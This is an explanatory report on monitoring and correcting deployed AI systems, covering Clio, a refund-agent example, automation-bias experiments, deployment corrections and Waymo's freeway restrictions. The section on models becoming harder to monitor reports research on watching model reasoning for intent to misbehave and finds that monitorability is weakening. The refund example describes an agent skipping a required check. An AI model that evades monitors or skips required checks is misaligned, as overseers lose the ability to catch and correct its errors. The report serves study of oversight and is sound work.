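Human reviewers provide the labels used to check a grader, and they can notice problems that no written criterion covers. But reading 100,000 conversations at three minutes each would take 5,000 hours, and Tamkin and colleagues point out that the work is repetitive and sometimes distressing. Organisations therefore review samples, which often miss rare failures. If one reply in 1,000 is wrong, a random sample of 100 replies has about a 90% chance of containing no wrong replies.

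Reviewers find more failures if they start with the conversations that a filter or grader has flagged. But those conversations leave out the failures that the filter or grader missed, and a team cannot use them alone to estimate how often the system fails. The team also needs to review some randomly chosen conversations.

Reports from users can contain information that no log has, such as that a refund never arrived. They cost the deployer little, but the users who send them are unrepresentative. One participant in NIST's workshops expected people to ignore automatic surveys unless they were unhappy, and some people do not know that they can report a problem. Users are especially unlikely to report mistakes in their favour, such as a refund they were not owed.

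### Summaries of use

Filters and graders check for problems that somebody has already thought of. Anthropic built Clio partly to find problems that nobody has thought of yet. Clio takes a large sample of conversations and has a model describe each one briefly, for example by the task the user wanted done, while leaving out private details. It converts the descriptions into embeddings and sorts similar ones into groups. A model then writes a title and summary for each group, and Clio arranges the groups from broad to narrow. An analyst can browse the groups without reading any conversations.

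Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It categorized them with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing, although real conversations may be harder to sort. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about 0.05 cents each.

Grouping conversations can expose behaviour that looks innocent in any one of them. In one case, many accounts were being used to ask Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were part of a coordinated effort to abuse the service, and removed them. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unforeseen problems after its October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer.

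Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is of little use for finding rare events, even serious ones. It cannot establish what a user intended or what happened after the conversation ended. Tamkin and colleagues treat the groups of conversations it produces as leads for further investigation, and at the time of the paper Anthropic did not automatically ban accounts based on them.

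### A worked example: an agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles 1,000 customer conversations a day. The agent can look up orders, read the returns policy and issue refunds. A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived broken. Under the shop's procedure, before issuing a refund the agent must find the order, confirm that it belongs to this customer, check that it was delivered within the past 30 days, and check that nobody has already refunded it. The shop records the following fields.

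| Field in the trace | This case | Why the shop needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Run number, case number, time | Run 1, case 8841, 10:42 | To join the steps and link them to later complaints |
| Versions of the model, instructions and policy | Model of 3 March, policy 12 | To see whether a problem began with an update |
| Customer's request | Kettle arrived broken | To compare the reason with the policy |
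| Each tool call, with its inputs and result | Order found, owner matches, delivered 12 days ago, $60 paid | To see which checks came before the payment |
| Approval | None required | To know whether an employee agreed |
| Final message | "We have refunded $60" | To compare the message with the payment |
| Number of steps, duration, cost | 5 steps, 9 seconds, 2 cents | To detect loops and waste |
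| Later outcome | Blank for now | To add complaints, disputes and reversed payments |

The agent never checked for an earlier refund. There had not been one, so the customer received the right amount, and the message and payment look correct. The list of tool calls is the only evidence that the agent might also have paid a customer who had already been refunded.

The shop computes several measures from these records. Its software applies a rule to every trace to calculate the share of refunds that followed all the required checks, which should be 100%. The software also tracks the number of refunds per day and the average number of steps per conversation. A grader judges whether the policy allows the customer's reason. Each month, employees review 100 randomly chosen refunds and decide whether the shop should have paid them. If they find three mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere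 from about 1% to 8%, so a rise to five the next month would be little evidence of a real change. Disputes and complaints arrive over the following weeks, and the case number links each one to its trace.

The shop sets two triggers in advance:

- If the agent issues a refund without a required check, pays more than the order was worth or refunds the same order twice, a named manager must review the case that day.
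- If there are more than 128 refunds in a day, the manager must review the agent before the next morning.

The limit of 128 refunds a day is three standard deviations above the baseline. At approval, 10% of the 1,000 daily conversations ended in a refund, or 100 a day. If the conversations are independent, the standard deviation of the daily number is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5. The software has to recalculate the limit on busier or quieter days. The shop might add a lower limit of 72, because a sharp fall could mean that the agent is refusing refunds customers are owed.

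The kettle case sets off the first trigger even though the customer was entitled to the money. The daily count would not have revealed this case, and the count could stay at 100 while half the refunds went to the wrong people. It can also rise for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a faulty batch of kettles, so the manager should check which products customers are returning before changing, say, the amount the agent may pay without approval.

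### What each organisation can see

The shop in this example could examine everything except the model itself. In practice, the records are often spread across several organisations. Suppose the shop bought its agent from a customer-service software vendor, which built it on another company's model.

| Who | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Requests and responses, patterns across many customers, the model's internals | Whether a refund was justified or what happened afterwards |
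| Vendor of the agent | The agent's instructions and tool calls at all the shops it serves | The model's internals, and complaints or disputes that a shop keeps to itself |
| Deployer (the shop) | Orders, payments, complaints, and whatever traces the vendor supplies | The model's internals, and the same failure at other shops |
| Customer | Their own conversation and whether the money arrived | Why the agent decided as it did |

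Suppose the developer updates its model, and the agent begins to skip the check for earlier refunds at 40 shops. Each shop might have too few extra disputes to notice a problem. The developer might notice a change in the pattern of tool calls, but it has no record of which refunds were wrong. If the shops report their disputes and the developer announces its updates, the vendor is in the best position to connect the two. Without that information, the vendor may know only that the agent is taking fewer steps, which could look like an improvement.

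Developers can see less of how their models are used than the table suggests. Some customers have agreements that bar the developer from keeping their data. If a deployer runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers, the developer normally receives no traffic. Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published results, though Anthropic runs Clio on some business traffic for safety investigations. Stein and Dunlop add that competition and privacy concerns make companies reluctant to disclose who uses their models.

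Monitoring is incomplete even within a single organisation. Naveed and colleagues divide a system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the agent's steps, the servers, and the application with its business results. None of their 94 sources described monitoring all five, and only eight covered four.

### The conflict with privacy

A useful trace contains names, orders, complaints and sometimes details about a customer's health or money. Sending it to an outside monitoring service may breach the shop's privacy policy. Sharing it with the vendor or developer may be unlawful without consent, and Rao and colleagues note that privacy commitments to business customers can also hinder sharing.

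Deleting personal details protects customers but can destroy evidence. If the account numbers are deleted, a reviewer cannot see that the agent opened the wrong customer's account. The shop could replace each number with a consistent code, so a reviewer would still notice two different accounts in one trace. But anyone with the key could reverse the codes, and even without it, the time and details of an agent's activity might identify someone.

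Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group whose summary still includes private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final groups. However, these safeguards do not mathematically guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information can leak from such summaries. The safeguards also remove detail that an investigator might need, so for safety investigations Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff link the results to individual accounts.

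How much monitoring is acceptable depends partly on whose conversations are monitored. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's chats with AI would limit political freedom. They mention the argument for monitoring use only by businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. That rule would cover the shop's refund agent but not a person at home asking a chatbot about an illness.

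### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which gives a grader or a human reviewer more to examine than the actions alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends more research and investment in reading this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It also cautions that the method misses some misbehaviour and that the ability to monitor models this way may be fragile. It asks developers to consider how their decisions in building a model affect that ability.

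AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In a May 2026 report based on 25 interviews with experts, AISI warned that testing before release, monitoring in use and investigating incidents could all become harder as models advance. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces the report.

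By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had reported measurements of the properties that make monitoring possible, tracked during AISI's pre-release tests of the most advanced models. Many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), recent incidents, including one in AISI's own tests, show that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, which makes oversight more important.

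These results come from tests of the most advanced models, so they do not show how often monitors fail for ordinary deployers. The shop's software can record every order lookup and payment whether or not the model writes out its reasoning. But without that reasoning, an employee investigating why the agent skipped a check will have less evidence.

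## Does monitoring catch failures, and do people act on the warnings?

A monitor prevents harm only if it catches a failure and somebody acts on the warning. Suppose it catches 80% of failures and staff act on 60% of its correct warnings, so they deal with 48% of failures. A more sensitive setting might catch 90%, but if the extra false alarms wore staff down until they acted on only 40% of correct warnings, they would deal with only 36% of failures.

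Hardly any research covers both whether monitoring catches failures and whether people act on the warnings. Studies of monitoring tools mostly use stored data and do not involve people. Studies of people mostly test how well they check a model's individual outputs, which is a different task from responding to a monitor's warnings.

### The evidence on monitoring tools

The broadest recent evidence is a review of 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues published in November 2026. The sources are 37 academic conference and journal papers and 57 pieces of practitioner or "grey" literature, which include 39 websites for monitoring tools, 16 preprints, a technical report and a blog. Sixteen of the 94 describe practitioners' experiences and propose no method of their own. The other 78 present a monitoring approach or tool, with the following evidence that it works.

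| Evidence | Academic papers | Grey literature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Offline or controlled test | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Test in live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | 54 | 78 |

In an offline test, researchers run the monitor on stored data, which often contains known failures. Only two of the 24 offline or controlled tests were user studies, in which practitioners tried the tool.

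Evidence is thinnest for text-generating models and agents. Of the 50 sources that cover them, 33 are tool websites, where vendors often give adoption figures instead of test results. For example, Coralogix says more than 4,000 teams use its product, and Superwise says it has monitored more than 10 billion model outputs, but neither figure measures how many failures the product caught or missed.

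Existing tests mostly measure technical qualities such as detection accuracy and speed, and rarely measure whether staff made better decisions or customers were better off. None of the sources covers every layer of a system, so a monitor may show that the outputs have changed without showing that the fault began in a data feed.

Tracing a fault to its cause is still largely manual work. It was also the most common difficulty, which 31 sources reported, while 30 reported unclear responsibilities or missing skills. The automatic responses were mainly blocking forbidden content and retraining the model, and both usually follow a preset rule regardless of what caused the problem.

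These are counts of publications, not of products in use or failures caught. A vendor may have tested its tool and kept the results private, and is unlikely to publish a trial on a product page. Naveed and colleagues also left out methods that had only benchmark results and no sign of practical use, which excludes a lot of academic testing. They looked at only the first 200 Google results, skipped websites whose terms restrict research use, and did not check the claims they recorded. The review shows that a deployer choosing a tool will seldom find public evidence that it catches failures in live use, but not that only nine of the 78 approaches work.

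A deployer can produce some of this evidence itself. Naveed and colleagues recommend fault injection, deliberately introducing faults to see what the monitor detects. A hospital could cut off a laboratory feed in a test copy of its system, then record whether an alarm goes off and how long staff take to find the cause.

### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many false or trivial warnings stop paying attention to them, which is called alert fatigue. Duke's nurses developed it with the hospital's older warning score, and engineers who receive alarms about models develop it too. Fifteen of the 94 sources report badly set thresholds or poor alerts, and Naveed and colleagues found that adding monitors or making them more sensitive often creates more investigative work without improving the response.

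If a team receives 40 alerts a week, each takes half an hour to investigate, and two are real, the team spends 20 hours finding two faults. An employee who has learned that 19 in 20 alerts are false has good reason to skim later ones.

Some of those alerts may have the same cause. A broken feed can set off one alarm for missing values, another for a shift in scores and a third for a fall in the number of pages. A single message would save time without hiding anything, but Naveed and colleagues list combining alerts as an unsolved problem. Their counts measure how often sources mention poor alerts, not how many real failures people missed because of them.

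### Automation bias

People can also rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. Errors of omission are a particular danger with monitoring, because a manager who sees no alarms may assume that the model is fine even though the monitor does not measure what has gone wrong.

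Most experiments measure errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. But the person might have got a hard case wrong without the advice, so a wrong answer alone doesn't prove automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes a stricter measure, in which the person answers before seeing the advice and researchers count how often a correct answer then changes to a wrong one.

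### Experiments on people who check outputs

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the larger experiments, which tested 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states before most hospitals had text-generating models. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays and judged how likely each of three causes was. They judged two cases without help, as a baseline, and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. About half the clinicians also saw images meant to explain the predictions.

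Clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. By those figures, clinicians would do better without a model if more than about a fifth of the predictions came from the biased one. When the biased model's predictions came with explanations, the loss was 9.1 points, but the difference could easily be chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations clearly showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

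The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
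|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column looks better compared with having no reviewer, because every wrong suggestion would then have stood. The very experienced radiologists corrected nearly half of them. But radiologists at every level also rejected some correct suggestions. If these rates applied to the last 40 mammograms, the very experienced radiologists would have been right about 71% of the time and the inexperienced ones about 62%, compared with 70% for the suggestions alone.

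Text-generating models can mislead doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, the doctors worked through six cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT or ignore them. The group given suggestions without errors scored 84.9%. The other group, whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases, scored 73.3%. If the whole difference came from those three cases, the errors lowered scores on them by an average of about 23 percentage points. Both groups had AI advice, so the gap measures the effect of the errors, although the newsletter presents it as the effect of using AI.

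Outside medicine, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Using the fair AI was more effective, reducing gender bias but not removing it.

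Some researchers suspect that laboratory studies exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent among experts doing tasks similar to their usual work.

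That criticism applies less to the experiments with clinicians and radiologists, who were doing familiar work. But those experiments were simulations with no patient at risk, and errors were far more common than in a product that had passed its tests. The frequent errors might have made participants more suspicious than they would be at work, or the lack of consequences might have made them less careful. The size of the effect in ordinary use is therefore still uncertain.

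### Green's argument

Many laws and policies rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

Green first argues that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. They follow an algorithm's bad advice and often override its good advice. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. London police officers who checked matches from a facial recognition system judged the matches correct three times as often as they actually were. The task is also inherently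 awkward, because an organisation adopts an algorithm that predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to spot the algorithm's mistakes.

Green also argues that an ineffective human check can do harm. Officials can approve a model they would not trust on its own, because a person will supposedly correct it, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they chose to put such a system into use.

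Green wants to keep people involved in decisions that use algorithms. Under Green's proposal, a government agency would have to show in advance that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can actually oversee it. The agency would then need public approval, and would have to keep checking how staff use the algorithm.

### Would training, time and authority help?

The usual reply is that oversight fails because organisations do it badly, and could do it better. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that over-trust has organisational and motivational causes, which the deployer controls, as well as causes in the system's design. Green accepts that oversight can probably be improved somewhat, and cites an evaluation of a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of its errors.

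Expertise in the task seems to help. The very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with 20 trainee radiologists, those at the higher training level had about 91% lower odds of automation bias, though the sample was too small to rely on that figure. There is less evidence that training people about AI helps. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had received such training and the errors still misled them, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

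More time might help, but *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that studies disagree about the effect of time pressure. The evidence about the effort of making a correction is better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. A deployer that demands a written justification for every override but accepts agreement with one click is probably encouraging agreement.

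Reviewers need authority to correct outputs, but having it does not help them identify which ones are wrong. The doctors in Pakistan were free to reject any suggestion, and the American judges could overrule the risk score and often used that power badly.

Explanations of a model's output have a mixed record. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Explanations aimed at a particular fault may do better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a benefit in an experiment on parole decisions.

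A cheaper measure, which Green cites as promising, is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's. This gives them an independent view to compare with the output, but it uses up much of the time the system was supposed to save.

Better models may make reviewers less careful, an effect researchers call "falling asleep at the wheel". *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites research in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but, when given a higher-quality one, performed worse than inexperienced recruiters.

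The experiments support the first part of Green's argument, that an organisation should not assume a reviewer will catch a model's errors, even if the reviewer is trained and free to disagree. Reviewers did catch some errors, and those with more expertise caught more. The experiments do not test the claim about cover, which concerns how officials behave and rests on cases such as Detroit. A deployer can apply that claim to itself by asking whether it would still use the model if reviewers corrected only a fifth of its mistakes; if it would not, it is using the reviewers as cover.

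### Checking one output or watching the whole record

Green's criticism applies to people who judge an algorithm's output when making a particular decision. Monitoring a system's overall record is a different job. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a person who approves each decision "in the loop" and one who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance "over the loop".

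If a model's error rate doubled from 5% to 10%, a doctor who sees 20 of its outputs a week would see two errors a week on average instead of one. Even before the change, the doctor would have seen two or more in about a quarter of weeks, so a week with two is no reason for alarm. An analyst with the outcomes of 2,000 cases would see about 200 errors instead of 100. Chance alone would normally move the original count by only about ten in either direction, so the change would be obvious.

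Bias is similarly hard to see in a single case. A recommendation to hire one man instead of one woman may look reasonable, and only a comparison across many applicants shows that the system favours men. This may partly explain why the professionals in Italy and Germany followed fair and biased advice equally often.

A doctor can also stop a mistake before it reaches the patient, and may know something missing from the record, such as a recent change in medication. The analyst often has to wait weeks for outcomes, and by then the harm has happened. The two jobs may also suit different people. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes subject experts, who can judge whether an output is right, from oversight specialists, who are trained to detect AI failures.

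People who watch the whole record may also be prone to automation bias, trusting a dashboard too much as a doctor might an automated diagnosis. The experiments described above all tested people on individual outputs, and the two user studies in Naveed and colleagues' review are too few to settle how well people respond to monitoring tools.

Green recommends tracking when reviewers override the model, for instance to check for racial disparities. The override rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are checking the outputs, because a reviewer who agrees with 99% of them may have an excellent model or may not be reading them. To find out, the deployer can give reviewers past cases that include known model errors and count how many of the errors they correct. It should also count how many correct outputs they reject, since the mammogram experiment shows that those mistakes can cancel out the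 benefit of the review.

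## What can be tightened short of switching a system off?

An organisation that finds a fault in a system can often tighten it instead of switching it off. Tightening means changing operating parameters so that the system may do less, or may act only with more checks. For example, a shop can let its agent look up orders but not pay refunds, and a taxi company can keep its driverless cars off certain roads. Part of the service keeps running while staff look for the cause of the fault.

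Many organisations seem to have no set process for restricting a system in response to a finding. In *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, Alsayed (2026) argues that oversight often ends with a report or a dashboard, and that nobody has specified which findings should lead to a restriction. Alsayed is affiliated with an AI assurance firm and draws on published literature rather than a survey of organisations, but a participant in NIST's workshops made a similar complaint.

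### Five kinds of correction

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the restrictions available to companies that develop the most advanced AI models into five kinds. It focuses on catastrophic risks that testing before release might miss, such as a model that helps people design a pathogen. Much of its approach comes from how cybersecurity teams respond to attacks.

| Kind | Examples |
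|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block particular people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list |
| Limits on frequency of access | Cap the number of prompts per hour, or the number of applications that other firms may build on the model |
| Limits on capabilities or features | Filter outputs, reduce how much text the model can take into account at once, stop customers from retraining it |
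| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications, offer a narrower version, cut off access to the web or other tools |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model from the market, cut the power to its computers, or delete it |

A developer can combine these restrictions. It might let only outside auditors retrain a model, or give an agent less freedom to act in high-stakes applications than in others. A list of approved users is especially useful in an emergency, because the developer can cut off unknown users while keeping access for an approved ambulance service.

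O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined company that raises its limit on prompts per hour. Agents built on its model used to stall a few minutes into each hour, but the higher limit makes them practical, and start-ups sell them to ordinary customers. Journalists then discover that someone is using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everybody except approved customers in safety-critical work, and raises it again several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding other controls. The model's weights stay the same throughout, but the old limit, which had looked like a matter of convenience, had made a dangerous use impractical.

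Some restrictions are weaker than their names suggest. A developer may try to remove a dangerous capability with further training, but O'Brien and colleagues note that one common method, training on human feedback, only steers the model away from dangerous outputs. The capability remains, and a clever prompt might bring it out.

A developer's restriction also affects every deployer that relies on the model. If a developer halves the number of prompts it accepts, a hospital's summarising tool may stop working at midday through no fault of the hospital's. O'Brien and colleagues therefore propose that developers and their customers agree on fallbacks beforehand, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human operators, and that contracts state that the developer may impose such restrictions. Their proposals rest on imagined scenarios and practices from other industries, so they are better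 evidence of what a developer could do than of how well it would work.

### The settings a deployer can change

Most organisations that use machine learning did not build the model, but they control some settings of their own. The developer cannot change some of these, such as the amount a shop will pay out without an employee's agreement. The table shows who usually controls each setting, though a contract or a product's design can change this.

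| Setting | What it limits | Side effect of tightening | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision threshold | Which scores lead to an action | Fewer false alerts but more missed cases | Deployer, if the product offers the setting; otherwise the vendor |
| Band of scores sent to human review | The cases the software settles alone | More work for staff, slower decisions | Deployer, sometimes with the vendor's help |
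| Rate limit | Requests or actions in a given time | Legitimate users wait | Deployer, vendor or developer |
| Spending or transaction cap | The size of a loss | Valid large payments stall | Deployer, in its payment system |
| Agent's permissions | The tools and data an agent can use | Staff must finish the agent's tasks | Deployer or vendor; the developer can restrict tools for all customers |
| Required approval | Actions taken without a person's agreement | Delay, and approval out of habit | Deployer or vendor |
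| Output filter | What reaches the user | Harmless replies disappear too | Deployer, vendor or developer |
| Places and conditions of operation | Where and when the system runs | Some people lose the service | Deployer, or a regulator by order |
| Version (rollback) | Exposure to faults in an update | Old faults return | Whoever runs the model |

The "if" in the first row matters a great deal to a hospital that bought its model, because if the product can only be switched on or off, the hospital must choose between too many alerts and none. The hospital can check which settings the product has before signing the contract by asking the vendor to demonstrate each one.

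The shop whose agent refunded a customer for a broken kettle without checking for an earlier refund could require an employee to approve every refund. At 100 refunds a day and four minutes each, that would take nearly seven hours a day, and the employee might soon approve refunds without reading them. Requiring approval only above $100 would take less time but would not have caught the $60 kettle refund. The shop could also take away the agent's permission to pay and have it prepare refunds for staff to send, which would take about as much staff time as approving every refund.

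A narrow condition on the payment tool is probably a better choice here. The shop's software could look up earlier refunds itself and reject any payment for an order that already has one, so nobody would be paid twice even if the agent skipped the check. This works because the shop knows which step went wrong and can write a rule that a computer can test. It has no such rule for deciding whether a customer's story about a broken kettle is true.

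Rollback is the natural response when a fault appears straight after an update. It is less useful when the fault comes from a change outside the software. If a laboratory has switched to a new test kit, last year's version of the model will receive the same shifted values as this year's. The earlier version may also be worse, as the first version of Epic's sepsis model was. A deployer that reaches a model over the internet can go back only to versions the developer still offers. O'Brien and colleagues add that a developer may have to withdraw several past versions together if it cannot tell which share the fault.

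### Raising the threshold in a hospital

Whether tightening makes a system safer depends on which errors become rarer and which become more common. Suppose a hospital's model scores 10,000 patients, of whom 500 will deteriorate. At the current threshold its sensitivity is 80%, so it flags 400 of the 500. Its specificity, the share of stable patients it does not flag, is 85%, so it also raises false alerts for 1,425 of the 9,500 stable patients. The nurses complain, and the hospital considers a higher threshold, which would lower sensitivity to 60% and raise specificity to 95%.

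| | Current threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 400 | 300 |
| False alerts | 1,425 | 475 |
| All alerts | 1,825 | 775 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 200 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 22% | 39% |

The higher threshold would give nurses 1,050 fewer alerts, of which 950 would have been false and 100 correct. A larger share of the remaining alerts would be right, but the number of patients who deteriorate without a warning would double. If a false alert takes ten minutes to check, the hospital would save about 158 hours of nursing time, or 95 minutes for each additional patient it misses, which does not seem worthwhile.

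That calculation assumes that nurses respond to every alert, which alert fatigue makes unlikely. If they act on only 60% of the correct alerts at the current threshold, a higher threshold would be safer as long as the shorter list led them to act on more than 80%. The hospital cannot tell this from the model's statistics, so it has to measure how nurses respond, ideally by trying the higher threshold on a few wards first.

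The answer also depends on how common deterioration is. If only 100 of 10,000 patients deteriorate, the same change would remove 990 false alerts and add 20 missed cases. That is about 50 false alerts avoided for each extra patient missed, compared with 9.5 in the first example. A threshold that suits intensive care may therefore be a poor choice for a maternity ward, and even on one ward a threshold can become unsuitable as the mix of patients changes.

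So a tighter setting is not always safer. The higher threshold is tighter in the sense that the system does less, and it suits a hospital whose main problem is exhausted nurses. A hospital whose model has begun to miss patients would want a lower threshold, which produces more alerts. In other uses, a false alert may be the worse error. If a bank's software freezes accounts it flags for fraud, each false alert leaves an innocent customer without money, while the bank can often absorb the cost of a missed fraud.

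A new threshold can also affect some groups of patients more than others. If the model gives women slightly lower scores than equally ill men, raising the threshold will miss more of the women who need help than of the men. Alsayed points out that different fairness measures can give conflicting results for the same system, and that these results can change with the threshold. A hospital that checked its model for bias at the old threshold therefore has to repeat the check at the new one.

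The hospital could use both thresholds, paging a nurse about the 775 patients above the higher one and putting the 1,050 between the two on a list for someone to review. About 100 of the patients on that list, or one in ten, will deteriorate. At five minutes a chart, reviewing the list takes about 88 hours. If the reviewer picks out 70 of those 100 patients, the hospital misses 130 patients in all instead of 200. The review has to happen soon enough to help, so reading the list once a day would not be enough.

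The band could also widen when the model receives unfamiliar data. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026), a framework drawn up with Swedish companies and public agencies, holds that where safety depends on people sorting cases, a model must report how uncertain it is or answer "I don't know" when its data have changed. A hospital could, for example, send every patient with a missing oxygen reading to a person, whatever the score. If the oxygen feed failed altogether, the reviewers would suddenly have thousands of charts to read, so the hospital would need a limit on the size of the list and a fallback for when it is exceeded.

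### Waymo's freeway restrictions

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, repeatedly limited where and when its cars could drive in 2026. Its first freeway restriction that year followed six incidents in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. Waymo described the incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. A company safety committee began meeting on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. The restriction applied only in Phoenix, according to American Bazaar (2026).

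On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. The committee met the next day and this time suspended all freeway driving until Waymo could find and address the root causes. During the suspension, a Waymo spokesperson told Fox News that the cars were still carrying passengers on surface streets in every city where the company operated. Waymo found that the cars had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. It began installing new software on June 16 and returning to freeways on June 25, 37 days after the suspension. The return seems to have been gradual, since Holt (2026) was still reporting it as news on July 29 in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

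The incidents then resumed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 in which cars entered closed lanes, and three more on November 9. In one episode that drew attention, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. The next day, another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

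This time the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) acted before Waymo did, barring the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, a DMV spokesperson said that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and that the latest incidents had happened despite the restrictions and fixes that followed the May incidents. Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country, although the order covered only California.

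Even the nationwide pause left most of the service intact. Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts 15 areas and reports that surface-street rides continued as normal while trained specialists tested cars on freeways from behind the wheel. Before it lifts the order, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

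A limit on operating conditions can take effect long before a repair is ready. On April 20 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected the water and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo changed its maps and weather rules the same day to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). When it filed the report on May 6, it was still developing the final fix. Waymo could act this quickly partly because it both develops and deploys the system. It owned all 3,791 affected cars, so it did not have to persuade customers to install a change.

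Outsiders may also need to impose such a limit at short notice. Under new California rules, emergency officials can electronically ask a company to keep its driverless cars out of an area, and the cars must leave or avoid it within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. To meet that deadline, a company must build and test the control in advance.

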